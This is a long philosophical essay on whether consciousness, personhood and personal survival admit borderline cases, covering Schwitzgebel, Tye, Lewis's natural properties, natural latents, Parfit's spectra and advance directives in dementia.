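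Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, argues more generally that the concept of a conscious state can't meet all four of the conditions he sets out for conceiving of borderline cases. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, explains the difficulty by comparison with baldness. We can imagine a row of men with less and less hair, but we have nothing comparable to vary in the case of consciousness. Anything that has felt qualities or a point of view is already conscious, so we can't build the series out of those, and building it out of neurons assumes a theory of consciousness that the ordinary concept leaves open.

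Simon's own argument starts from the claim that every borderline case has a description that shows competent speakers why it is borderline. For example, "five foot ten" shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of European men. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, any physical description of a brain, however full, could fit a creature that plainly feels nothing, so it can't show us that the creature is a borderline case. Simon argues that other descriptions fail too, because they merely assert that the case is borderline or shift the problem to another word.

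### Tye's conclusion about the basic constituents of nature

Tye thinks that the sharpness of consciousness leads to a paradox. A sharp property can't be identical to a vague one, and every plausible physical candidate for consciousness is vague. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch once suggested that consciousness consists of neurons firing in rhythm at about 40 cycles per second, but 40.0001 would presumably do as well as 40, and "about 40" has borderline cases. If consciousness isn't physical, however, it seems that it must have appeared suddenly at some point in evolution, when some vaguely defined arrangement of neurons came about, and Tye finds this very hard to believe.

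Tye concludes that consciousness has existed from the start as a basic feature of the smallest constituents of nature, such as quarks and electrons. This is a form of panpsychism, though he doesn't hold that everything is conscious.

According to Schwitzgebel, Tye holds that an animal is conscious when its parts, which all have the basic feature, are in the right cognitive arrangement. It can be indeterminate whether they are, so a snail can be a borderline case of a conscious animal even though the basic feature is sharp and all electrons have it.

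### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel argues that either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious things, or there are borderline cases. He defends the last option by arguing against the other three.

The view that nothing is conscious is hard to believe, and it doesn't avoid the question of borderline cases. People who reject the philosophers' notion of consciousness still need some notion of what a person with a toothache has and a stone lacks, and we can ask whether *that* has borderline cases. Someone who thinks everything is conscious, down to each electron, still has to explain which collections of particles, such as pairs of electrons, are further conscious beings. If every collection is, however scattered, each particle in your body belongs to an absurdly large number of conscious beings. If only some are, we have to ask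 whether the line between them and the rest is sharp.

The remaining possibility is that consciousness begins with a sudden jump, which might be large or small. A large jump might resemble water freezing, when many properties change together. We should then expect memory, attention and planning to change together whenever consciousness began. Waking up is often sudden, but people are already conscious when they dream, and anesthesia involves a variety of intermediate states. Nobody has found such a jump in fetal development, or a clean break between two groups of animals. A defender could say that the jump is small, and that consciousness switches on while almost everything else stays the same. But then consciousness would hardly affect what a creature does, and we would lose our usual evidence for it.

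If the jump is small, the first conscious creature has only a speck of experience. Schwitzgebel asks which animal this could be. A lizard sees a good deal, so if it has visual experience at all, it presumably experiences more than one gray dot. Ants and snails also sense too much to have only the minimum. That leaves only very simple systems, and counting those as conscious brings us close to panpsychism again.

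The positive reason for accepting borderline cases is that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as sharing information, learning flexibly or representing oneself. Schwitzgebel doesn't claim to know where the borderline cases are. Land snails might be borderline if consciousness requires flexible learning of the kind bees have, and social mammals might be if it requires sophisticated self-representation.

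Epistemicists won't be persuaded by the objection to sharp lines, because they think even "green" has a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel suggests that they read him as claiming that "conscious" is vague in the same way as "green", whatever that amounts to. A more serious limit is that the argument assumes consciousness arises from gradual natural processes, and someone who is certain that consciousness is sharp can reject that assumption instead.

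### What we can't imagine

Schwitzgebel grants that we can't imagine what a borderline conscious state is like, but he argues that it is contradictory to demand this before accepting that such states exist. If there were definitely something it was like to be in the state, it would be definitely conscious and so not borderline. The same demand applied to color would be to reject borderline shades of green until one of them matched a sample of definite green.

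Tye argues that sharpness belongs to the nature of consciousness and isn't just a mistake in our idea of it. We think of gold as yellow, but we can imagine finding out that it isn't. If sharpness were only part of our ordinary idea of consciousness, we should likewise be able to imagine consciousness without it, and we can't. But if Schwitzgebel has correctly explained why we fail, we would fail whether or not borderline consciousness exists, so our failure isn't evidence against it.

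In *Is Consciousness Vague?*, Geoffrey Hall criticizes Antony and Simon on different grounds, based on how vagueness affects knowledge. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a woman coming out of anesthesia feels anything. Nobody can know what isn't true, so it can't be determinately true that she knows she feels something, or that she knows she feels nothing. If vagueness in consciousness carries over to our knowledge of it in this way, we shouldn't expect anyone to identify a borderline experience by introspection, so we would expect to lack clear examples even if such experiences occur.

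### When the concept runs out

David Papineau also thinks that it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious, but he attributes this to the word "conscious" rather than to the thing's lying midway on a scale. In human beings, a certain kind of brain activity always accompanies a certain functional organization, and the word might refer to either. Papineau compares it to an Inuit word for whale oil after a petroleum product that looked and worked the same came into use. The word covered the new product only if it meant anything with that look and use, rather than a substance from whales, and its earlier use probably didn't settle which it meant.

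Suppose a silicon duplicate of a person had the same functional organization but no neurons. We could know all about how it works and still have no answer to whether it is conscious, because we have never needed the concept of consciousness to distinguish neurons from their function. This differs from the case of a half-awake patient, who might be halfway between conscious and nonconscious. Schwitzgebel is less sure about the duplicate's kind of indeterminacy. He thinks that "conscious" refers to one obvious property that all our experiences share, even if we don't know what that property consists in.

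Papineau's view also points to a gap in the argument for sharpness. Simon argues that "conscious" has no borderline cases because our use of the word connects it so loosely to physical descriptions. He notes that Papineau uses the same loose connection to argue that the word is indeterminate. Simon also uses "borderline case" in a special sense, on which a case can be indeterminate without being borderline. So even if his argument succeeds, the question about the silicon duplicate may have no answer.

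Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, proposes that different groups of scientists may stipulate which of several overlapping natural categories they mean by "conscious", within limits set by the evidence. Chin argues that biologists legitimately do this with "species". Chin quotes David Chalmers's objection that whether a mouse has experiences isn't up to us to define. The objection is especially strong for questions of moral status. A stipulation might help researchers compare results, but if what we owe the duplicate depends on whether it suffers, researchers can't change what we owe it by choosing a definition.

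### Partial broadcast in an AI system

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that borderline consciousness might be common in AI systems even if it is rare in humans. He starts from global workspace theory, probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, which holds that the mind contains many specialized processes and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. If you are absorbed in a book, your auditory system may register a distant car horn without your experiencing it. Once you attend to the horn, information about it becomes available for thought, speech and memory, and on this theory your experience of the horn consists in that availability.

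In the standard version of the theory, information in a human brain either spreads to all these processes or fades out, so borderline cases are rare. But engineers don't have to build an AI system this way.

Suppose a robot has ten subsystems and something damages its arm. If the damage signal reaches all ten, global workspace theory implies that the robot consciously registers the damage. If the signal never leaves the arm's controller, the robot doesn't. Now suppose the signal reaches five subsystems, including memory and the control of movement, but not speech or long-term planning. The robot protects its arm and later avoids the machine that hurt it, yet it can't report the damage or weigh it against its other aims. The theory doesn't say how many subsystems information must reach, and taking the robot apart wouldn't tell us. If the theory is correct, it may be indeterminate whether the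 robot experiences anything when its arm is damaged. (Partly connected workspaces could also make it unclear how many subjects there are.)

Schwitzgebel suspects that humans may be less of an exception than they seem. Processes outside our attention might often be borderline conscious, and introspection and memory might make them seem clear-cut afterwards.

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how far a system integrates information, and its axioms imply that any given system is either conscious or not. Schwitzgebel thinks these axioms have unacceptable consequences. He also regards the theory as a close relative of panpsychism, so it may classify some very simple systems as definitely conscious.

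### What would settle the dispute

A well-confirmed theory of consciousness would settle much of the question of whether consciousness has borderline cases. If global workspace theory were confirmed, researchers could study partial broadcasts directly, and borderline consciousness might seem no stranger than a virus that is neither clearly alive nor clearly not. Confirming integrated information theory would favor a sharp line. Evidence that many mental functions change together whenever consciousness begins would also favor one, although finding this in humans wouldn't show that it must hold for machines.

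However, researchers test these theories mainly on people who can report what they experience. Two theories could agree about every human report and still disagree about the silicon duplicate, so further experiments on people might never settle which is correct. If Papineau is right, there may be nothing to settle. Philosophers who trust the zombie argument will add that no physical theory can show that a creature is borderline. The disagreement depends largely on whether our grasp of consciousness from the inside reveals its nature. For anyone who thinks consciousness depends on gradual brain processes, the case for borderline consciousness seems stronger, since that view can explain why we fail to imagine borderline cases.

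### Personhood without consciousness

Even if consciousness has no borderline cases, "person" may still be vague, because other grounds for moral status come in degrees. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend an account that doesn't require consciousness. They argue that an AI system without experience could have both of Rawls's moral powers, the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. The first requires understanding principles of justice and acting on them even when the system could gain by breaking them. The second requires forming, revising and pursuing a view of what is worthwhile, which need not mention feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe current AI systems have these powers.

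One of their arguments imagines a system that has both powers but no experience. An upgrade then gives it as much sentience as a shrimp and changes nothing else. If persons must be sentient, the system goes from the status of a chair to that of a full and equal citizen, which seems out of proportion to the change. They think making status rise with sentience doesn't help, because a human who feels pleasure and pain only weakly would then be less than a full person.

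The first of these arguments is less decisive than it looks, because small changes can also complete the two moral powers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that there are hard cases near the minimum that Rawls requires, but they think this minimum matters because it marks whether an agent can take part in fair cooperation. That ability also comes in degrees, since a system might keep to fair terms under mild temptation but not under severe temptation. They also doubt that a system lasting only a few minutes could be a person, but don't say how long it must last. So their account avoids the dispute about consciousness but still leaves borderline persons.

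A view that grounds status in preferences needs an account of what a preference is. If a preference is a stable tendency to rank outcomes and act on the ranking, the damaged robot might clearly prefer to keep its arm intact, even if it is indeterminate whether it feels anything. If a preference also requires feeling, whenever it is indeterminate whether a being is conscious, it may also be indeterminate whether it has preferences.

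## Whether natural categories could settle what "person" refers to

Supervaluationists think that "person" has several acceptable precisifications because our use of the word doesn't determine a single boundary. But what a word refers to may depend on more than how people use it. If only one candidate boundary matches a real division in nature, "person" might refer to the category with that boundary, even if no speaker chose it or knows exactly where it lies.

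### Lewis on eligible referents

David Lewis developed this idea in response to an argument by Hilary Putnam. Suppose we write down everything we would believe at the end of inquiry, and an interpretation of our words counts as correct if it makes all those sentences true. As long as the sentences are consistent and the world contains enough things, countless absurd interpretations will count as correct. "Cat" could refer to a random scatter of objects if we reinterpreted our other words to compensate. Adding the sentence "'cat' refers to cats" doesn't rule out these interpretations, because an absurd interpretation can make that sentence true too.

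Lewis thought it obvious that our words have fairly definite referents, so something besides our own sentences must limit what they refer to. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that the limit comes from the things we refer to. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them are more alike. "Grue", an invented word, applies to things that are green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Green is fairly natural, while grue things have much less in common. On this view, if our use of a word fits green and grue equally well, the word refers to green.

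Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), counts the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, as the most natural. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to physics. "Cat" still refers to cats and not to something in physics, because the correct interpretation best balances naturalness and fit with what we say. Lewis added that "the terms of trade are vague", so he expected moderate indeterminacy to remain.

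In the 100-stage series, our use of "person" fits boundaries at stages 40, 50 and 60. Suppose that at stage 50 the separate systems of the brain begin to work together, so that memory, attention and behaviour all change at once, and that nothing similar happens at the other two stages. On Lewis's view, the boundary at stage 50 could then be the correct one, and "person" would have only one precisification. If an equally important change happened at stage 60, two would remain. If development were smooth throughout, naturalness might not rule out any of the three.

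Dougherty illustrates these possibilities with the word "orangutan". If exactly one natural kind lies close to our use of the word, "orangutan" refers to it, and the boundary may be precise but too fine for biologists to discover. This helps epistemicists, who otherwise have to explain how imprecise usage could fix a sharp boundary. But Dougherty also imagines Jasmine, an ancestor of today's orangutans with slightly different genes. A group that includes her may be just as natural as one that excludes her, in which case it is indeterminate which group the word refers to.

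Richard Boyd, whom Dougherty quotes, thinks some natural kinds must have unclear boundaries. New species arise through intermediate populations, so a classification with no borderline cases would misrepresent how evolution works. Human development and the gradual improvement of machines seem more like the evolution of species than like the sudden change at stage 50.

Sud, in *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness*, sets out a popular form of argument against combining the claim that personhood is a perfectly natural property, like charge, with the claims that personhood has borderline cases and that the world is precise. If the argument works, anyone who holds that personhood is perfectly natural has to accept either that it has a hidden boundary or that the world is vague. Lewis's theory doesn't require perfect naturalness, since a less natural property can still attract a word's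 reference.

### What a natural latent is

Lewis describes natural properties in terms of real likeness, but it is hard to test whether the members of a proposed category are really alike. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a mathematical test for a related idea. They ask when two agents, such as a human and an AI system, can be sure of translating between their different concepts. They note that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have mostly worked out the possible referents before they hear it.

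A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The bias of a die is latent, for example, while the rolls are observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, or two large sets of them, and let Λ be a latent variable. Then Λ is a *natural latent* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
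2. **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once we have that estimate, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one portion barely helps us predict the motions in a distant portion.

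Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of Alice's.

The outline of the proof starts by assuming that Alice's latent is natural, so X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in it. Any information they share must also be in Bob's latent, since otherwise we could still learn about X₂ from X₁ after knowing Bob's latent. So Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from either observation alone, which is the redundancy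 condition. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

This gives a fairly precise sense in which a concept can belong to the world rather than to one observer's way of thinking. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that natural latents can ground most everyday concepts, such as cars and trees. But a given pair of observations may have no natural latent, and the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob divide what they observe in the same way. In the case of "person", the latent that explains why different signs of feeling go together may not be the one that explains why different signs of reasoning do, and the theorem doesn't determine which to call personhood.

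### Two clusters and a case in the middle

Suppose we score 20,000 beings on a scale of mental ability. The scores form two equal bell-shaped clusters with means of 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The lower cluster contains simple machines and the upper contains persons. We split the beings at random into two batches of 10,000.

Once we know the means, spreads and sizes of the clusters, the scores in one batch don't help us predict those in the other. We can also estimate each mean to within a few hundredths from either batch alone. The description of the clusters is therefore approximately a natural latent between the batches, and Alice and Bob can expect to agree closely about it.

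Now take a being with a score of 2. It is equally far from both means, and the two bell curves have the same height there. For a being with score x, the probability of belonging to the upper cluster is

P(upper | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(8 − 4x))

| Score | Probability of belonging to the upper cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 1.9 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

Scoring another million beings would determine the clusters even more precisely, but the probability at 2 would stay at one half. A natural latent can therefore settle what a category is without settling whether the middle case belongs to it. The same applies to dogs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes the natural latent between individual dogs as a summary of their general properties, separate from the details of any particular dog. Two people could agree on that whole summary and still not know whether to call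 a certain wolf hybrid a dog.

### Whether the middle case has a hidden answer

One reply is that the probability of one half expresses ordinary uncertainty. In the mathematical model, a being with a score of 2 comes from one cluster or the other, but its score doesn't show which. This reply would be right for two species of fish that overlap in length, since a genetic test could tell them apart. More measurements also make unclear cases rarer. If we draw the line at 2, about 2.3 percent of beings fall on the wrong side for their cluster. With a second, independent score that separates the clusters equally well, the best line leaves only about 0.2 percent on the wrong side.

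But our only reason to believe in the label is that it helps explain further observations. The brain-injured patient's doctors already know all the facts, so there is nothing further to explain. An epistemicist can insist that she has a label anyway, but the clusters are no evidence for it, because a single curve with two peaks describes the same scores without any labels. The label is even less plausible for a growing human, because a human at stage 45 is on the way from the first cluster to the second rather than having come from one of them.

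Another reply is that nature sometimes supplies a threshold. If mental abilities arrived together, like the changes in freezing water, very few beings would score near 2, and any line through the gap would classify nearly everyone correctly. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* derives sudden transitions in a simple case where all the observations are jointly Gaussian. As correlations between two separated observers weaken, the concepts they share lose components one at a time rather than blurring. However, these transitions concern which features a shared concept includes, not which individuals fall under it, and the piece acknowledges that the real world does not even approximately match this simple case.

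A real gap between the clusters would be a good reason to draw the line there. But engineers could build a machine that scores 2, and if they built thousands, they would fill the gap. Two clusters might then no longer be the best description, even though the beings that scored 0 and 4 would not have changed. It would be strange if filling the gap changed what we owe those beings.

A defender of natural categories might also point out that the theorem allows small errors. Cases near 2 are rare, so a rule that sorts individuals into two groups could still count as approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell's example shows why this doesn't help with borderline cases. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, her second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty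 about the result of the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. But almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For those coins, she learns very little about the first result from the second batch.

Suppose Alice draws the line between the clusters at 1.9 and Bob draws it at 2.1. Only 1 percent of all beings score in between, but Alice and Bob disagree about every one of them. Close agreement on average is enough for most purposes, such as prediction and communication, but it doesn't help someone decide what to do about one of those beings. The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. An earlier post by Wentworth, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), warns that mixing in a small amount of a different distribution can undermine the guarantee.

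### Whether a moral word should follow nature

Even if nature has a sharp division near our use of "person", it isn't obvious that a moral word should refer to it. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson argue that moral realists can best answer the Moral Twin Earth problem by appealing to reference magnetism, the idea that some natural properties are easier to refer to than other properties. If one of these easier properties is close to both our use of "person" and Twin Earth speakers' use, both words refer to it despite the differences in use. No such property lies near our use of "bald", which would explain why the reference of that word does shift with use.

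It is hard to say what makes some properties more eligible than others to be what moral words refer to. If it is naturalness in the scientific sense, moral words may refer to the wrong things. The species *Homo sapiens* is a fairly natural category, and nearly every being that most people call a person belongs to it. If naturalness and use together made "person" refer to the species, Warren's space traveler could discover that intelligent aliens were not persons simply by examining their biology. One could answer that this interpretation fits our use badly, since we think persons have claims because of what they can feel and do. But then the category is determined by our moral beliefs, and naturalness contributes little.

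Other categories are also scientifically natural and useful for prediction without being morally important. The difference between male and female mammals is about as natural as any in biology, and it explains many correlations in anatomy and behaviour, but it makes no difference to moral status.

Moral realists can avoid this objection by appealing to moral divisions instead of biological ones. Dougherty describes a view on which ethical kinds attract our ethical words just as natural kinds attract words like "orangutan". On this view, "person" could refer to an ethical kind that does not follow species boundaries. But we could not necessarily use statistical clusters to find the boundary of that kind, or to determine whether other kinds attract the word equally strongly. Critics can also explain the stability of moral words without such kinds, for instance by appealing, as Wedgwood does,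 to the role of these words in practical reasoning.

Natural categories seem more useful for the traits on which personhood depends. If a being must be able to feel to be a person, it is reasonable to let a natural category fix what "feel" refers to, since the word is supposed to pick out something real in animals, and perhaps in machines, regardless of how we talk. A sharp natural boundary between beings that feel and beings that don't would rule out some precisifications of "person", but it would not settle how much feeling makes up for a lack of reasoning.

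## When it is indeterminate whether a person survives

It can be unclear whether the person who exists after a change is the same person who existed before it, even when each is clearly a person. "Same" here means the same individual, however much that individual has changed. A white billiard ball painted red is still the same ball, and a woman whose character changes after an accident is usually still the same woman. More drastic changes to her brain may leave no answer to whether she has survived. Most people find this harder to accept than borderline baldness because they care so much about their own survival.

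### Parfit's spectra

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined three ranges of operations. In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon has many switches. Each replaces a few of your memories with apparent memories of Napoleon's life and makes your character slightly more like his. If the surgeon flips them all, your brain survives but none of your psychology does. In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some percentage of your cells with exact duplicates, all at once. At the far end, they destroy your body and use new matter to build a replica that remembers your life and thinks as you do.

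In both ranges, either your brain or your psychology continues, so someone could say that you survive every operation. The Combined Spectrum rules out this answer by changing both together. The new cells now differ from yours, so the more of them the surgeons put in, the more the resulting person resembles Greta Garbo at the age of 30. At the far end, they destroy your body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. This person plainly isn't you, because nothing connects her with you.

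The range therefore contains either a sharp line between survival and death or cases where whether the person survives has no answer. Parfit finds a sharp line incredible because the difference between life and death would depend on a few cells and a slight change of character. No experiment could locate the line either, because we would have no reason to trust the opinions that people who woke from the middle operations had about who they were.

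Parfit admits that a sharp line would make sense if each of us were a soul, or some other entity separate from brain and body. We might have found evidence for this if brain damage had always either left a person's psychology intact or replaced it completely. But people can lose their psychology bit by bit. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range "Will that person be me?" is an empty question, because if you knew which cells and memories would carry over, you would already know everything about what was going to happen.

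We could still decide where to draw a line, but Parfit argues that it would be irrational to regard the operation just before an arbitrary line as about as good as ordinary survival and the next one as about as bad as death. He concludes that what matters is mostly psychological continuity and connectedness, rather than identity. These are the links of memory, intention and character that normally hold between the parts of one life, and connectedness comes in degrees.

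### Fear of future pain

Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, had already described a case in which it is hard to believe that the question of whether you survive is empty. A man who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow, but will erase your memories first. You would still be afraid, since you could also wake from an accident in pain and with no memory. He will then change your character, give you false memories, make them fit the life of another living man, copy them directly from that man's brain, and finally put your memories into the other man. No step gives you a reason to stop being afraid, and the last changes only what happens to somebody else.

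The same procedure, described from the outside, looks like two people exchanging bodies. Suppose you must choose beforehand, on selfish grounds, which body will later receive $100,000 and which will be in agony. It seems sensible to give the money to the body that will have your memories. Williams finds both descriptions persuasive, although they conflict. He tentatively sides with the fear and would send the pain to the other man's body, but he calls this choice risky.

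If you are afraid of future pain, hearing that it is indeterminate whether you will be the one who feels it would not help. When one of five prisoners is going to be hurt, each can be somewhat afraid, because it will turn out either that he is the one or that he isn't. If it is indeterminate whether the man in pain will be you, neither answer will ever turn out to be true. You can't imagine the pain from the inside without assuming that it will be yours, and if you decide that you can't imagine it that way, you seem to assume that it won't be. You might feel ambivalent about him, as you would about a treasured object that had undergone a puzzling transformation, but that already treats him as separate from you. Nor can you expect ambivalent pain, since his pain will be definite.

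*Problems of Philosophy* (2023), a set of course notes, turns this reaction into an argument. If it is indeterminate whether I am the same person as Q, it is indeterminate whether I see the white room that Q sees. But it can't be indeterminate whether I see a white room, so it can't be indeterminate whether I am Q. The second premise is plausible if it means that nobody half-sees a room. But Q definitely sees the room, and the only indeterminacy is about whether Q is me. So someone who thinks that consciousness has no borderline cases can still accept borderline survival.

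Williams's series also keeps the same brain throughout. If that is why fear seems appropriate at every step, the problem returns in the Physical Spectrum, where surgeons can replace any proportion of a brain. It is hard to know what to feel in these cases, but that doesn't show that there is an answer.

### One operation, several verdicts

Suppose Vera is about to have an operation from the middle of the Combined Spectrum. The woman who wakes will be connected with her to degree 0.6, where 1 is the connection between one ordinary day and the next. This woman will have a severe headache, which Vera would count as 100 units of misery if it were certain to be hers. How much should the headache trouble Vera if she cares only about herself?

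According to epistemicists, the headache either will or won't be hers, and nobody can know which. Vera is in much the same position as one of the five prisoners. If she is 60 percent confident that she will survive, the headache should trouble her as much as a 60 percent chance of one. But on Williamson's explanation of vagueness, slightly different habits of speech would have moved the line between surviving and not surviving. The operation and the headache would have been the same, so it is hard to see why Vera should dread the headache in one situation and not in the other. If "same person" is referentially stable, such differences in speech wouldn't move the line, but then Williamson's explanation of why we can't know where the line is no longer applies.

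Supervaluationists say it is determinate that Vera either will or won't survive, but indeterminate which. On Field's measure, she should then have zero confidence that she will survive and zero confidence that she won't. Her zero confidence in surviving seems to be a reason to ignore the headache, but her zero confidence in not surviving leaves her no ground for relief, which is a numerical version of Bernard Williams's complaint.

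On David Lewis's account, as Robert Williams (2014) explains it in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, survival can hold to a degree. A person is a series of short-lived stages, and two stages belong to the same person if their connectedness exceeds some boundary number. Our use of "person" doesn't fix that number. If the acceptable boundary numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a connection of 0.6 exceeds 60 percent of them, so it is true to degree 0.6 that Vera survives. But with a different range, the degree of survival can differ from the degree of connection. If the acceptable numbers are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, a connection of 0.6 yields a degree of 0.5, and any connection above 0.8 counts as full survival.

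Lewis wanted to combine Parfit's view of what matters with the common belief that identity matters. Robert Williams shows that this requires a further assumption about belief. Parfit would have Vera weight the headache by her degree of connection to the woman who wakes, which gives 100 × 0.6 = 60. If she cares only about her own misery, she should count it as 100 × C, where C is her confidence that the woman who wakes will be her. The two rules agree only if C = 0.6, so Vera has to be 60 percent confident that she will survive, even though she already knows all the facts.

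Supervaluationists who keep every statement either true or false can't simply adopt a policy of always ignoring the later woman or always giving her full concern. Robert Williams points out that if selfish concern should follow identity, the first policy amounts to treating Vera as dead and the second to treating her as alive, so either policy means treating her indeterminate survival as determinate.

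A more literal idea is that survival itself comes in amounts, just as moral status might. *Surviving, to Some Degree* defends this with the case of Freddie, a miner whose employer records his mind once a year. If he dies, the company builds a duplicate of him from the last recording. (Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, discusses a similar scheme as "survival insurance".) Freddie can take a job that pays 100 units but carries an 80 percent chance of a fatal collapse, or spend the time on coffee worth 50. If he dies, the duplicate gets the money. Soon after a recording, he regards the duplicate as himself to degree 0.9, and nine months later only to degree 0.25:

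- At 0.9, mining is worth (0.8 × 100 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 100) = 92, so he mines.
- At 0.25, it is worth (0.8 × 100 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 100) = 40, so he has coffee.

The calculation explains why a miner might reasonably take fewer risks as his last recording gets older, but it counts only the payouts. Suppose the rest of Freddie's life is worth another 1,000 units to him. At 0.9, mining is worth (0.8 × 1,100 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1,100) = 1,012, and coffee is worth 1,050, so even a fresh recording doesn't justify the risk. His caution also doesn't prove that survival comes in degrees. He might think the duplicate is someone else but still care about it in proportion to how many of his memories it keeps.

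### From "indeterminate" to "unimportant"

Survival could still matter if it has borderline cases, just as consent matters even though a drowsy patient may be a borderline case of giving it. The Combined Spectrum supports the narrower conclusion that a trivial difference can't have all the importance of the difference between life and death. Someone can accept this and still say that survival matters and that its importance fades gradually, as on Lewis's account.

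In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives another argument that would apply even if every question about identity had an answer. He claims that personal identity just consists in certain physical and psychological facts, and that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. He imagines that he is partly paralysed and that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft his head onto his brother's body. People who think that a person is a body must say that he would die. But this death would consist only in his getting a new torso and limbs, and nobody who thought he survived would regard that as a disaster.

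Mark Johnston replies that lesser facts can matter because of what they add up to. He also objects that if everything consists in facts about particles, none of which matters in itself, then Parfit's principle implies that nothing matters. Parfit answers that he means a closer relation, in which someone who knew the physical and psychological facts, and understood the word "person", could work out who had survived. Knowing the language and how the particles moved would not be enough to work out the relevant facts about a person.

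This deals with the particles but not with Johnston's first point. A friendship consists in conversations, favours and shared memories, and anyone who knew all of these could work out that two people were friends. The friendship matters even if no single conversation does. Parfit could say that the conversations matter together, but a defender of survival can say the same about the links that make up a life. The two sides would then disagree very little about Vera, because both would let her concern vary with the links.

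They might still disagree about which links count. Parfit (1993) allows that someone could accept one of his arguments against the importance of identity and still think that the links must have their normal cause, the continued existence of enough of the brain. He reports Unger's view that all that matters is whether enough of the brain survives to support minimal psychological functioning. On that view, you should fear pain at every point of the Psychological Spectrum, as Bernard Williams thought.

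### Whose preference binds

Vera borrows 10,000 euros before her operation and promises to repay it. The woman who wakes owes the money if she is Vera. Robert Williams notes that vague identity can make it indeterminate who has obligations because of earlier events. If it is true to degree 0.6 that this woman is Vera, it is true to degree 0.6 that she owes the full 10,000 euros. She owes 6,000 only if obligations weaken as psychological connections do, a theme of Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). Unlike a debt, a promise to testify in court can't shrink in this way. The lender may find it simpler to recover the money from Vera's savings, since creditors can also claim against a dead person's estate.

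The question is more serious when the earlier person takes the benefit and leaves the burden. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Robert Williams imagines someone who can enjoy a holiday now if the being who emerges from an identity-scrambling machine does hard labour later. This is a good bargain if the two are the same person and repugnant if they aren't. In another case, the earlier person can expose the later one to a 90 percent risk of death to save a stranger from an 80 percent risk. Doing so is heroic if she is risking her own life, but wrong if she is risking someone else's.

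Advance directives can have the same structure. Some people ask in a living will that doctors stop their heart if brain damage leaves them irreversibly unconscious, and Parfit thinks we should do as they ask. A patient in that state has no present wish that conflicts with the directive, so it makes little practical difference whether they are still the person who signed it.

Severe dementia is harder because the patient may still want things. Suppose that Ruth, at 65, signs a directive refusing antibiotics if she ever becomes severely demented, partly to spare her family the cost of her care. At 80 she doesn't recognize her daughter or remember the directive, but she enjoys music and asks for more of it. Then she gets pneumonia. If she is the same person, the considered wish in her directive conflicts with her present one, and we have to decide which has more authority. If she is a different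 person, the directive is a stranger's instruction to let her die. If it is indeterminate whether she is the same person, the directive's authority over her is at best indeterminate. But her wish to go on listening to music is determinately hers, and that seems a good reason to give her the antibiotics.

Many people will deny that Ruth's identity is indeterminate. She has the same body and much of the same brain, and the first step of Bernard Williams's argument suggests that a person facing total amnesia should still fear the pain that comes after it. By the same reasoning, someone just diagnosed with dementia should fear pain they will suffer late in the disease. If a directive's authority depends on psychological connectedness rather than identity, it fades as the disease advances. A refusal of treatment would then have more force in mild dementia than in severe dementia, the stage for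 which Ruth wrote hers. Defenders of directives can reply that some wishes bind us even when no one psychologically connected to their author remains, since we carry out the wills of the dead. But a will disposes of what belonged to its writer, and the dispute is over whether Ruth's directive does too.

Recorded and rewritten minds raise the same problem. Suppose Freddie makes a promise a month after his last recording, then dies in the mine. The duplicate made from that recording doesn't remember the promise. If the duplicate is Freddie, he is still bound by it, because people who forget their promises are still bound by them. The company's decision to pay him Freddie's wages doesn't settle whether he is Freddie.

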